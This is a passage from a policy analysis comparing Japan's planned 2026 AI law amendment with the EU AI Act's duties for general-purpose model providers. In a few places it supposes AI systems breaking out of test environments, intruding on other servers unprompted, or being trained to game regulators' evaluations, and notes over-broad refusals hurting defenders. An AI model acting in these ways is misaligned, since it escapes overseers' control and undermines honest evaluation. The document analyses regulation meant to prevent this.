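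The council had expected a legal duty alone to influence companies, including foreign ones. This is plausible, because a large company may not want to tell its customers, investors or the Japanese state that it has disregarded an act of parliament. The council also wanted government procurement guidelines that would encourage suppliers to improve safety. A company that cooperated would gain a better reputation and perhaps public contracts, and officials would learn enough to revise the guidelines.

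The council based its fear of overcautious companies on the habits of Japanese firms, but most of the generative AI used in Japan comes from abroad, as the council itself acknowledged. JEITA, the Japanese electronics industry association, made this point in the consultation and said the debate should not rest on the character of Japanese companies. It added that many foreign companies had higher ethical standards than Japanese ones. But a company with high ethical standards may still be unwilling to answer a Japanese official, and its willingness depends partly on how much business it has in Japan.

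### Comply or explain

The government's August 2026 draft code on intellectual property shows how it hoped to influence companies without sanctions. The dispute behind the code went back at least to the consultation, when individuals asked for compulsory disclosure of training data and foreign companies urged caution. Asia Today, citing the Yomiuri newspaper, reported that by April 2026 members of the LDP were complaining that foreign services produced images resembling Japanese anime and manga characters without permission. They wanted companies to explain what data they had used and how they prevented such images.

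AI businesses that accept the code are asked to disclose information about their training data or explain why they do not. An artist could learn something even from a refusal. If one company discloses its sources and a rival refuses, citing trade secrecy, customers can compare the two companies, and officials can ask why the rival's secrets need more protection.

Companies have more freedom under the intellectual-property code than under Japan's corporate governance code, which uses the same method. The Tokyo Stock Exchange requires listed companies to explain any departure from the governance code, but an AI company that declines to accept the intellectual-property code does not have to explain anything. The companies most likely to sign are those that already have respectable practices to disclose, so a long list of signatories would be weak evidence about the companies that don't sign.

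### The companies that did not cooperate

In its November 2026 outline for amending the Act, the government acknowledged that some providers had not cooperated with investigations, according to Infobae, which relied on an account by the website Startup Fortune. This is evidence on whether companies would cooperate without penalties, but the account omits the companies' names, their number and the questions they declined to answer. The government was also arguing for stronger powers at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise refusals.

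The admission still weakens the theory behind the Act. A company's main duty under the Act is to cooperate, which is much easier than securing weights or delaying a model. If some companies would not even answer questions, the state has little reason to expect them to accept a more demanding duty merely because it is in a statute. The refusals do not prove that these companies were unsafe, or that the guidelines had no effect on the others. A company might refuse to answer in order to protect its trade secrets, and another might follow every guideline without telling the government.

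The council had reserved legal regulation for matters in which voluntary effort could not be expected to work. Answering investigations had apparently become one of them, so the council's own rule now supported regulating it by law. That is a good argument for a penalty for withholding information, but a weaker one for compulsory safety measures, which need separate evidence that developers are neglecting the risks.

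In April, the LDP members had noted that the EU could penalise companies for withholding information, and feared that Japan, without penalties, would find it harder to get the information it needed. The working group had described much the same danger in February 2024, in its scenario about the Western developer.

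## What would Japan's planned amendment of 2026 require of developers?

The Japanese government's outline of November 2026 would require companies that offer highly capable AI services in Japan to take precautions against cyberattacks, CBRNE attacks (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive) and AI that behaves in unexpected ways. The companies would also have to report serious harm and answer official questions. A company could face a penalty for defying officials, but not for having poor safeguards if it did whatever they asked.

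Officials still have to turn the outline into a bill, and they have left nearly all the numbers for later.

### From manga to malware

The LDP members who called for penalties in the spring of 2026 were mainly concerned about deepfakes and copyright. Asia Today reports that in April the party's subcommittee on AI and Web3 (loosely, blockchain-based internet services) drafted proposals for the government. The draft asked the government to consider penalties for companies that refused to report when asked, and to investigate companies whose services repeatedly produced material that infringed copyright. The subcommittee also asked for state support for Japanese self-driving AI and for special zones to speed up the use of AI robots.

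The LDP published its AI White Paper 2.0 on 19 May. MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026) describes flexible regulation through soft and hard law, with stronger protection for creators and possible fines under the AI Promotion Act. In its 2024 white paper, the party wanted binding rules for models with extremely large risks. By 2026 it was also considering penalties for more ordinary harm.

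By June the government was more worried about hacking. It was already revising its six-month-old AI Basic Plan, the policy programme drawn from the Act. The draft revision highlighted the growing risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks, and officials had in mind advanced models such as Claude Mythos, from the American developer Anthropic, according to Jiji Press' *Japan seeks global alliance with developers to curb AI risks*. The cabinet adopted the new plan on 14 July. One Asia Lawyers Group's newsletter *日本のAI法制* (2026) quotes the plan's promise of an "active and constant review" of Japan's AI rules, including the Act. The promise did not commit the government to penalties, but it gave ministers a reason to reopen a law that had been fully in force for less than a year.

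The shift from copyright to hacking affects the people who complained first. The November outline covers a few kinds of serious danger and leaves other problems to existing laws and guidelines. An artist who suspects that a foreign company trained its model on her drawings would still depend on copyright law and the voluntary intellectual-property code. Nothing in the outline suggests that the new penalties would apply if the company declined to explain its training data.

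### Thirty days from first meeting to outline

In October the government set up a working group on the design of AI rules, under the expert panel that advises it on AI strategy. Joji Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the seven-member group. Three other members, the lawyers Tonomura and Okada and the law professor Ikegai, had helped write the 2024 draft. The other three were a computer scientist, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's largest business federation. No member came from a consumer group or an organisation of creators.

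The group first met on 28 October. Akihisa Shiozaki, a vice-minister at the Cabinet Office, told members that simply arguing over whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough. According to 日本時事新聞, which cites the official minutes, members found that the state's power to investigate under Article 16 of the Act worked only in some respects. One member suggested that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law.

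Members also found a gap in Article 16. Its wording on cases of harm covers only violations that have already happened, so officials may be unable to use it to ask for a report when they only fear that a new model could help hackers shut down a power station. Another member pointed out that sector laws mostly govern situations close to the use of AI, so the development and testing of models had no such rules.

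The minutes record several concerns that regulation could go too far. Members did not want an AI law to take over every problem that privacy law or sector laws could handle. They expected companies that could not tell whether the law covered them to become overcautious, and they feared that a law Japan could not enforce abroad would burden mainly Japanese companies. But the group also discussed emergency orders and direct penalties, which would punish unsafe conduct itself, for cases involving public safety.

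On 9 November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told an international AI security conference organised by the French government that Japan would review the Act and related rules. Two days later, the working group's secretariat presented a draft. It divided AI into systems above and below a certain level of capability, and risks into specified risks and all others. The draft identified a strong need for new hard law only for the specified risks of highly capable AI. Everything else would stay under existing laws and guidelines.

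The secretariat also distinguished companies that provide AI from people who use it. Criminal law and sector laws already covered much of what users might do, but did not adequately cover providers. The draft therefore gave priority to providers and proposed a safety duty, reports to the state, official recommendations, and orders backed by penalties.

The meeting of 11 November was closed to the public. The South Korean broadcaster SBS, citing the Mainichi newspaper, reports that the government wanted a way to punish companies that ignored requests to correct serious threats. The government planned to finish the overall design by the end of the year.

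On 18 November the working group considered a fuller outline by circulating papers rather than meeting. On 27 November, thirty days after the group's first meeting, a government AI strategy panel presented the outline of a bill. Three of the group's members had been working on a similar idea since 2024, which makes the speed less surprising. The speed may explain why the outline contains so few figures.

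### What a provider would have to do

The working group's paper of 18 November lists five things for the law to include, as 日本時事新聞 sets out from the Cabinet Office document:

1. a duty to take measures that keep people safe from AI risks;
2. a duty to report serious harm, together with a state power to demand reports;
3. state powers to recommend and order safety measures;
4. penalties for breaching reporting duties or orders;
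5. a larger role for Japan AISI, which already evaluates the safety of models.

The paper gives little detail about the safety measures. Press reports on the outline of 27 November are more specific. Kyodo, as relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that a company would have to make its AI refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or produce biological weapons. The company would also have to prevent its AI from taking actions such as unexpectedly breaking into another company's servers.

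These examples require quite different work. A developer can make a model refuse by training it to recognise dangerous requests and putting filters around it. But a hospital's security engineer and a criminal may ask nearly the same question about a flaw in the hospital's software, so a model that refuses both makes the hospital harder to defend. Refusals do not help against an AI system that breaks into a server when nobody has asked it to. To guard against that, the provider has to restrict which computers the system can reach and watch what it does there.

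The government plans to leave such technical details to its own guidelines, Infobae reports, so that they can change as models change. Under the 2024 draft, industry would have written the detailed standards. The new plan would take the definition of adequate safety away from companies, but officials would need enough expertise to write it. The guidelines would also leave room for argument about what the statute strictly required, and a company could find out for certain only when officials ordered it to do something specific.

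The reporting duty would apply when a company detected serious harm or a concrete risk of it. Accidents would count as well as crimes, and VOV mentions incidents in which an AI system malfunctions. The state could also demand information, since officials may hear of a problem from a hospital or a foreign government before the provider reports it. Shiozaki has said the rules are meant to ensure that the state can get the information it needs about AI in an emergency.

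The 2024 draft and the 2026 outline both rely on reports, orders and penalties, but the obligations differ considerably.

| | 2024 draft | 2026 outline |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Designated developers of foundation models | Providers of highly capable AI services with enough use in Japan |
| Dangers | "Particularly high-risk areas", undefined | Cyberattack, CBRNE misuse, unexpected AI behaviour |
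| Detailed standards | Industry codes | Government guidelines |
| Internal and external safety testing | Required | No separate duty |
| Protection of unreleased weights | Required | No separate duty |
| Publishing capabilities and limits | Required | No separate duty |
| Regular reports on compliance | Required | No separate duty |
| Reports of serious harm | Information on demand after an incident | Required without a demand |
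| Inspection of premises | Included | Undecided |

The newer plan is much clearer about the dangers than the 2024 draft. A company that offered a model that would help people make nerve agents would fail in its main duty under the newer plan. The 2024 draft did not require the company to withhold such a model.

In other respects the plan is weaker. Testing might reappear in the guidelines, because a company can hardly know that its model refuses dangerous requests without trying some. A requirement to protect unreleased weights would be harder to include, because the working group would regulate providers of information-processing services that use AI, and an unreleased model provides no service to anyone. One member had noted at the first meeting that development and testing lacked rules, and the secretariat's draft of 11 November had left open which stages to regulate. The focus on services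 may leave development and testing largely without rules.

Companies would send their reports to the government, but the five items do not require them to publish anything. Researchers, customers and rivals could not compare a company's promises with its conduct unless the government or the company released the information.

### Which services would count

The law would cover a service only if it were capable enough to be dangerous and if enough people used it in Japan.

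The working group wanted to cover AI capable of playing a central role in causing serious harm. A model that could guide an amateur through each stage of making a nerve agent would presumably qualify, while one that only repeats what is in any school chemistry book would not. The group was also prepared to exempt services whose specialised design keeps the risk small, which might include a powerful system that only forecasts the weather. The government has mentioned training compute as a possible measure of capability. At the first meeting, a member objected that the amount of computation needed would fall over time, and someone suggested measuring capabilities as well.

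The working group gave two reasons for considering use in Japan: a Japanese law should cover only services that could cause serious harm in Japan, and a foreign company should be able to tell that Japanese law applies to it. A company with many Japanese customers has good reason to expect that it does. The group thought that the law should cover any service with a certain amount of use in the country "as a matter of course", wherever the company is based. Services with no intended users in Japan and no other link to the country would fall outside the law.

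The user test makes good legal sense but is a poor guide to danger. One competent terrorist adds far more to the risk of a nerve-agent attack than ten million Japanese people who use a chatbot for homework and recipes. A criminal gang abroad could also attack Japanese hospitals using a service that has no Japanese customers, and Japan's rules might not require the provider to have safeguards or file a report. The test is easier to defend in practice, since a company with a large Japanese business has more reason to obey.

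Companies that merely build an already regulated AI service into their products would face lighter duties. The working group considered it reasonable for the upstream provider to take the safety measures, and wanted the government to think carefully before imposing the same duties on these companies. Benesse would therefore probably not have to test whether the model behind its homework helper could assist a hacker, but its supplier would.

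The argument works only when there is a regulated supplier. Suppose a Japanese company downloads the published weights of a capable Chinese model and runs its own service with them. The Chinese developer may have no service in Japan and no contact with the company. Either the Japanese company must take the safety measures, though it did not train the model, or nobody must. Members raised the issue of open-weight models whose developers are unknown at the first meeting, but the published accounts of the outline do not explain how the law would treat such models.

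The outline names no companies. Jiji Press reports that the government apparently has OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Infobae, citing the Seoul Economic Daily, adds Google and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. These names are guesses, because the thresholds that would determine which companies are covered have not been set.

### The hospital case, step by step

Under the present Act, if criminals used a foreign company's model to hack Japanese hospitals, the company could refuse to answer questions and face no fine. Suppose the same thing happens after parliament passes the amendment, and the company's service is capable and popular enough for the law to apply.

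The company's first obligation would be to report the serious harm once it detected it, even if the state had taken no action. Suppose it stays silent, and the government hears about the attack from the hospitals.

Officials then demand a report on how the criminals used the model, which safeguards were in place and how the company had tested them. The company ignores the demand. This is the first point at which the outline clearly allows a penalty. The penalty would be for withholding information from the state, and officials have not yet shown that anything was wrong with the model.

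Officials can pursue the safety problem at the same time. They might ask Japan AISI to test the public version of the service and discover that it still writes working attack software on request. They could then recommend that the company strengthen its filters and close the criminals' accounts. If the company also ignores this recommendation without a valid reason, it would still face no penalty for doing so, but officials could issue an order, according to Infobae and Kyodo. A company that obeys the order can be penalized only for ignoring the earlier demand for a report, while one that doesn't can also be penalized for disobeying the order.

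A company that refuses to give information may therefore be penalized directly, but one that refuses to improve safety may be penalized only after a recommendation and then an order.

That is why the outline calls the penalties indirect. Under a comparable speeding law, drivers would be fined only if they refused a police officer's order to slow down. If the company in the hospital case had answered promptly and repaired its filters when asked, it would have paid no penalty under this law, even if its carelessness had closed the hospitals for a week. The hospitals might still sue it for damages under other laws.

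There are decent reasons for this approach. Experts do not agree on how well a model must resist misuse, and parliament would find it difficult to define a criminal offence for a filter that was not quite good enough. A company that receives an order learns what it must do before anyone punishes it. Companies would also have less to fear from honest mistakes, which was important to a working group that wanted to keep Japan's policy of promoting AI.

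The disadvantage is that a company has less reason to be careful before officials notice it, which is most worrying for attacks so severe that even the first would be a catastrophe. Officials could act earlier by recommending changes whenever they judged a company's precautions inadequate. But they would first have to find the weakness, and a company would have no duty to send them regular reports that might reveal it. Finding it would therefore depend heavily on whether Japan AISI tested important models soon after their release, which is a good reason to enlarge Japan AISI. The outline does not specify how far its role would grow, although its staff may carry out technical investigations.

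The wording also leaves some doubt about what would trigger a penalty. In explaining the indirect approach, the paper of 18 November refers to companies that ignore a recommendation or a demand for a report, but its list of provisions refers to breaches of reporting duties or orders. Reports on the later outline support the version in which only an order is enforceable, which would give a company more chance to object before it risks a penalty.

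It is also unclear, and may matter more, whether a company could be penalized for failing to report serious harm without being asked. The "reporting duties" in the list include this duty, but Infobae mentions a penalty only for ignoring an order or a request for a report. On the narrower reading, the company in the hospital case could hide the attack without risking a penalty as long as officials never learned enough to question it, even though that is when they most need a report.

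### What the companies asked for

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: the Japanese firms NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions, Google, and the Japanese subsidiaries of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office asked them about advanced risks such as cyberattacks and CBRNE (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive) terrorism, their own precautions, and what rules they thought were necessary. It published four of the submissions but withheld those from Sakana AI and OpenAI Japan.

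Anthropic Japan asked for the most regulation of any respondent whose submission 日本時事新聞 summarises. It called developers' voluntary efforts insufficient and supported clear rules and government supervision for developers of the most advanced models. It proposed legally binding requirements, including reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept one another's requirements, so that one evaluation of a model and one report would be enough everywhere. Reports to the Hiroshima AI Process could count towards the Japanese duty.

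Anthropic would benefit from such rules. It already has to satisfy regulators elsewhere, so a Japanese law that accepted the same documents would add little work for it while placing duties on less careful rivals. The proposal still has merit, because a report every six months would give officials something to examine before an incident, and nothing else in the outline does.

Google was more cautious and advised against rigid regulation of frontier AI. It asked the government not to create duties that apply before a company offers its AI. It said that if Japan wanted incident reports, it should match them to existing reports on cyber incidents and limit them to cases such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. Google also asked for safety standards that applied to every provider, regardless of its size, home country or whether it published its models' weights.

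Limiting reports to actual damage would spare officials many minor alerts. But a provider that discovered a hacker using its service to prepare an attack on a Japanese hospital would have no duty to tell Japanese officials until the attack had succeeded.

SB Intuitions, an AI developer in the SoftBank group, was concerned about fairness between Japanese and foreign companies, as SoftBank had been in the early 2025 consultation. It argued that if services from foreign companies or foreign servers escaped the law, the burden would fall on providers that took precautions in Japan. It wanted the rules to work the same way wherever a company was based. It also said the state should ask for no more information than it needed and should not make the disclosure of trade secrets too burdensome.

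The working group's paper, dated a week later, contains much that the companies wanted. It promises to align Japanese rules with foreign ones, avoid duplicate procedures, take account of trade secrets and cover foreign services. It does not include the half-yearly risk reports that Anthropic proposed or mention counting Hiroshima reports towards the legal duty. The government also declined to limit reports to actual damage, as Google had suggested, and would require companies to report concrete risks as well. Google was only partly successful on another point, because the outline treats foreign and Japanese services alike but its user test would exclude some providers with few users in Japan.

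The companies should not get credit for every resemblance. Members of the working group had already raised the problem of foreign companies on 28 October, and three of them had written about sharing information with overseas developers in 2024. Outsiders also cannot tell what OpenAI and Sakana AI requested. It seems fair to conclude that the outline would be fairly comfortable for large developers that already follow similar laws elsewhere, and that those developers had a chance to explain their needs before officials completed it.

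### What the government has not decided

The Nikkei newspaper reported that fines under the amendment could reach ¥100 million (about $627,000), which is the most quoted figure about it. But according to Infobae, the official outline sets no amount, and the government would choose one by looking at other Japanese laws on digital services.

When parliament strengthened Japan's privacy law in 2020, for example, it set a maximum fine of ¥100 million for companies that disobey an order from the privacy commission, the same figure that Nikkei reported. The maximum for refusing to give the commission a report was only ¥500,000. If the AI bill followed that pattern, the company in the hospital case would risk a fine of about $3,100 by ignoring the demand for information, and it might accept that fine to keep its test results secret. The outline leaves open whether the government will follow this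 pattern.

Nikkei also reported that officials might inspect the premises of companies with weak safeguards. The outline of 27 November leaves open whether this power is necessary. Without it, officials would have to rely on companies' documents and on whatever Japan AISI could learn from outside.

| Open question | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| How capable must the AI be? | Capable of a central role in serious harm; training compute is a possible measure |
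| How many users must it have in Japan? | Enough to pose a risk; no number |
| How quickly must a company report harm? | No deadline; American state laws serve as reference points |
| May officials inspect premises? | Under consideration, with limits and protection for trade secrets |
| How large are the fines? | No amount; other Japanese digital laws serve as reference points |

Depending on the answers, the same outline could become very different laws. A high capability threshold might cover only a handful of American services, while a low one could include Japanese developers that the government is trying to promote. A 72-hour deadline would help officials warn other hospitals during an attack, but a 15-day deadline might mainly help them reconstruct it afterwards.

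The government plans to consult the public and must also reach agreement with the parties in the ruling coalition. It hopes to submit the bill to the ordinary parliamentary session of 2027. Ordinary sessions usually open in January and run for 150 days, so parliament could pass the amendment by the middle of the year. Even then, companies would not know in detail what their models must refuse to do until the guidelines came out.

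## How does the European Union bind developers of general-purpose models?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has imposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Unlike Japan's planned amendment, the Act lets officials fine a developer for inadequate safety work without first ordering it to improve. The duties fall on the provider, the company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office.

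Most of the EU's AI Act deals with finished AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Articles 51 to 56 deal with general-purpose AI models, its near equivalent of foundation models. They require documents from almost every provider of such a model, but safety measures only from providers of models with "systemic risk".

### Documents for every general-purpose model

In *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. The 20,000-chip cluster that would need about 145 days to reach South Korea's threshold would pass this one in about three and a half hours.

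The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for the provider. It must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the AI Office on request. It must explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that want to build it into their own products. It must have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, including a way to identify owners who have reserved their rights. And it must publish a summary of its training content, following the AI Office's template. An illustrator who suspects that a company trained on her drawings can at least read that summary, whereas companies can choose not to sign Japan's intellectual-property code.

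Open-source developers are exempt from the first two tasks if they publish the weights and explain the model's architecture and use. They must still provide the copyright policy and the public summary, because the weights do not show which books or drawings were used in training.

A company that only adjusts someone else's model does not usually become its provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional cases, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a threshold for the adjustment of one third of the computation that went into the original model. Under the same guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider. Japan has not published how its outline would treat local services built on downloaded foreign weights.

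| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary open-source model | Systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for officials | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream integrators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is foreign | Yes | No | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

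### Which models pose a systemic risk

Under the Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a systemic risk must come from the abilities of the most powerful models, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products that depend on the model. Unlike a flaw in one company's homework helper, a model's ability to guide amateurs through making a nerve agent would qualify, because every product built on the model might give the same help.

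Officials cannot observe this kind of risk directly, so the law uses training compute as a proxy. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed dangerous enough to qualify. The same 20,000 chips would need about two weeks to do that much computation. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. A company that plans a large enough training run may therefore have to report it before the model exists. Japan's 2024 draft raised the question of how a government could discover the size of an unpublished model. The EU relies on the company's report, but the Commission can also classify an undeclared model itself if it learns of one.

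The provider can contest the classification in its notification, but the European Commission's *Article 52* allows this only "exceptionally", and the provider has to prove its case. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the arguments must concern what the model can do. A company might succeed by showing that its expensive training run produced a mediocre model, but arguing only that its customers are trustworthy should not be enough.

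The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The criteria in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII* include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. A provider can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

A large number of users can therefore bring a weaker model into the EU's upper tier, but a very capable model stays there even if few Europeans use it. Under Japan's outline, by contrast, a service with too few users would fall outside the law.

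### The four added duties

Article 55 gives providers of systemic-risk models four further duties.

The first is to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming. The company must document these tests.

Second, the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from the model's development, release or use. This is the broadest of the four duties, and it applies before release as well as after. If a company found that its half-trained model was breaking out of a test environment, it would have to address the problem even though no customer had access yet. The duty does not apply to a model that a company uses purely internally, without affecting anyone's rights or supporting a service to others, because the law does not consider that model to be on the market.

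The third duty is to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible remedies.

Finally, the provider must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber threats. Japan's 2026 outline has no separate duty to test models or to protect unreleased weights.

The Act leaves these obligations open-ended and does not define how many red-teamers are enough or how strong the defences around the weights must be. Most of those details are in another document.

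### How the Code of Practice turns duties into steps

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, researchers and others. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes it as a voluntary way to show compliance that does not replace the law. Its chapters on transparency and copyright help providers with the Article 53 duties. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the most advanced models and works roughly as follows.

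1. The company writes a safety framework that describes its tests, the level of risk it would not accept and what it will do as a model approaches that level. It gives the AI Office a copy.
2. For each model, it identifies the systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people.
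3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. Outside evaluators normally take part.
4. It compares the results with the limits in its framework. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must not proceed until it has reduced it.
5. It adds safeguards, such as filters or restricted access, and protects the weights against thieves and its own staff.
6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, and normally updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

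The fourth step requires companies to hold back a dangerous model, which Japan's 2024 draft did not. But each company largely decides what level of risk is acceptable, so a careless developer could set a lax limit and stay within it. The AI Office can object, so its judgment of the frameworks matters at least as much as its checks on whether companies follow them.

Anthropic's proposal for half-yearly risk reports in Japan closely resembles the sixth step. To comply with such a rule, a signatory would need to do little more than translate its existing documents.

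The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with actual deadlines. The clock starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

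The company updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. Deadlines are shorter when a warning might still protect someone else than when officials mainly need an accurate account.

### Who signed, and what the others must do

Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter in 2025. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included no Chinese developers.

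A company that refuses to sign the Code must still meet the duties. Article 53 requires it to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", and Article 55 has the same rule for systemic-risk models. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their measures with the Code and explain the gaps. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information, since officials would know less about their methods. Meta can therefore protect its weights in its own way, but it has to persuade the AI Office that the protection is adequate.

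Signing the Code has a smaller legal benefit than companies might expect. The European Commission's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) promised signatories less burden and more legal certainty, but the Code does not create a presumption that a signatory obeys the law. Only a European harmonised standard, which a recognised standards body writes at the Commission's request, could create that presumption. A signatory that follows every step might still have to defend its conduct, though the Commission would embarrass itself if it fined a company for doing what the Code recommends.

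### What the Commission can do

A foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years, answers the AI Office and cooperates with its inquiries. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives officials a contact in the EU, although the representative may have no power over the provider.

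Companies had duties for a year before the Commission gained powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice". If these dialogues fail, the Commission can demand documents and further information. It can then evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it suspects a systemic risk. After that, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict access to the model, or withdraw it from the market.

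The European Commission's power to evaluate models is stronger than anything in Japan's outline. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to request source code, weights and the same access that the provider's own employees have. They can appoint outside experts, after checking for financial or contractual ties to the provider. They can also require the provider to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity. A developer that saw the test questions in those logs might train its model to pass the tests without making it safer.

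The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a breach and there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to public health. In non-urgent cases, the Commission sends a provider facing a fine its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages. It generally has five years from the offence to impose the fine, although investigative steps can restart that period.

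Suppose criminals use an American company's systemic-risk model to shut down hospitals in Germany. If the company has signed the Code, it must send the AI Office a first report within two or five days of learning that its model was involved, depending partly on whether the disruption counts as irreversible. If the AI Office then asks for the company's cyber tests and finds that it ran hardly any, the Commission can begin proceedings for a fine, because the company has already broken Article 55. Under Japan's outline, officials could not penalise the company for the missing tests alone.

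WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to any provider with turnover above €500 million. Article 101, which sets these limits, also allows fines for refusing to provide information, giving misleading answers and denying access to a model.

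Japan's 2024 draft cites a larger European fine, of 7% of turnover or €35 million. That is the maximum under Article 99 for prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for neglecting the tests in the hospital case and up to €1.4 billion for a prohibited practice. The comparison in the 2024 slides therefore exaggerates the fine that a foundation model developer could face in the EU for poor safety work.

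### The first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that more than 30 companies had received requests in two main areas, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. He would not name the companies.

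According to Mondaq, some requests concerned safety and security, including outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release, while others concerned copyright and training content. Its count for the copyright group alone is more than 30 companies, none of which had published a detailed training summary or joined the informal dialogues. Regnier's figure appears to cover both groups, so it is unclear how many developers had to answer questions about safety.

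If Mondaq's account of the copyright group's requests is right, more than 30 companies had published no adequate summary a year after the duty to do so began, when the Commission could not yet fine them. This is limited evidence of how companies respond to a duty that is not yet enforced. Some may have had a valid reason, because providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

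Companies probably have to answer the requests, even though they were titled "Simple request for information" and Regnier also called them simple. In other parts of EU law, a company may decline to answer a simple request. But Mondaq describes these requests as legally binding, and Article 91 requires providers of general-purpose models to supply the information the Commission requests.

Regnier confirmed that the Commission had recently discussed cybersecurity risks with OpenAI and Anthropic, but would not say whether either had received a formal request. Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies. On 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. Receiving a request does not mean that a company has broken the law. The Commission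 will face a harder decision if an important developer gives a poor answer.

### What the Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). This law postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028.

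The Omnibus left Articles 51 to 55, the Commission's powers over model providers and the fines in Article 101 unchanged, and it did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. A headline about Europe delaying its AI rules could easily give a Japanese legislator the opposite impression.

The amendment slightly changed the status of the Code. The Commission can no longer give a code of practice general legal force through a separate act. It now assesses whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result. The amendment confirms that following the Code remains one way to comply and that a company can choose another.

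In a larger change, the AI Office itself now supervises most products that developers build on their own models, such as ChatGPT, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties until the company complies. The inspection powers do not extend to the rules for general-purpose models. An official could therefore visit OpenAI's European offices to investigate ChatGPT as a product, but when investigating the safety testing of the underlying model would have to rely on documents, access to the model and questions to the company.

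From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Providers whose systems can foreseeably produce such material need adequate safeguards. The 7% fine applies because this is a prohibited practice. A foundation model developer that sells its own image generator may therefore risk a larger fine for lacking these safeguards than for failing to test its model for nerve agent risks.

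### Too much paper or too little proof?

European companies have complained that the Act burdens them before they know what it requires. In July 2025, leaders of more than forty companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Parliament and Council later acknowledged in an amending law that delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected, but they said this only of high-risk systems.

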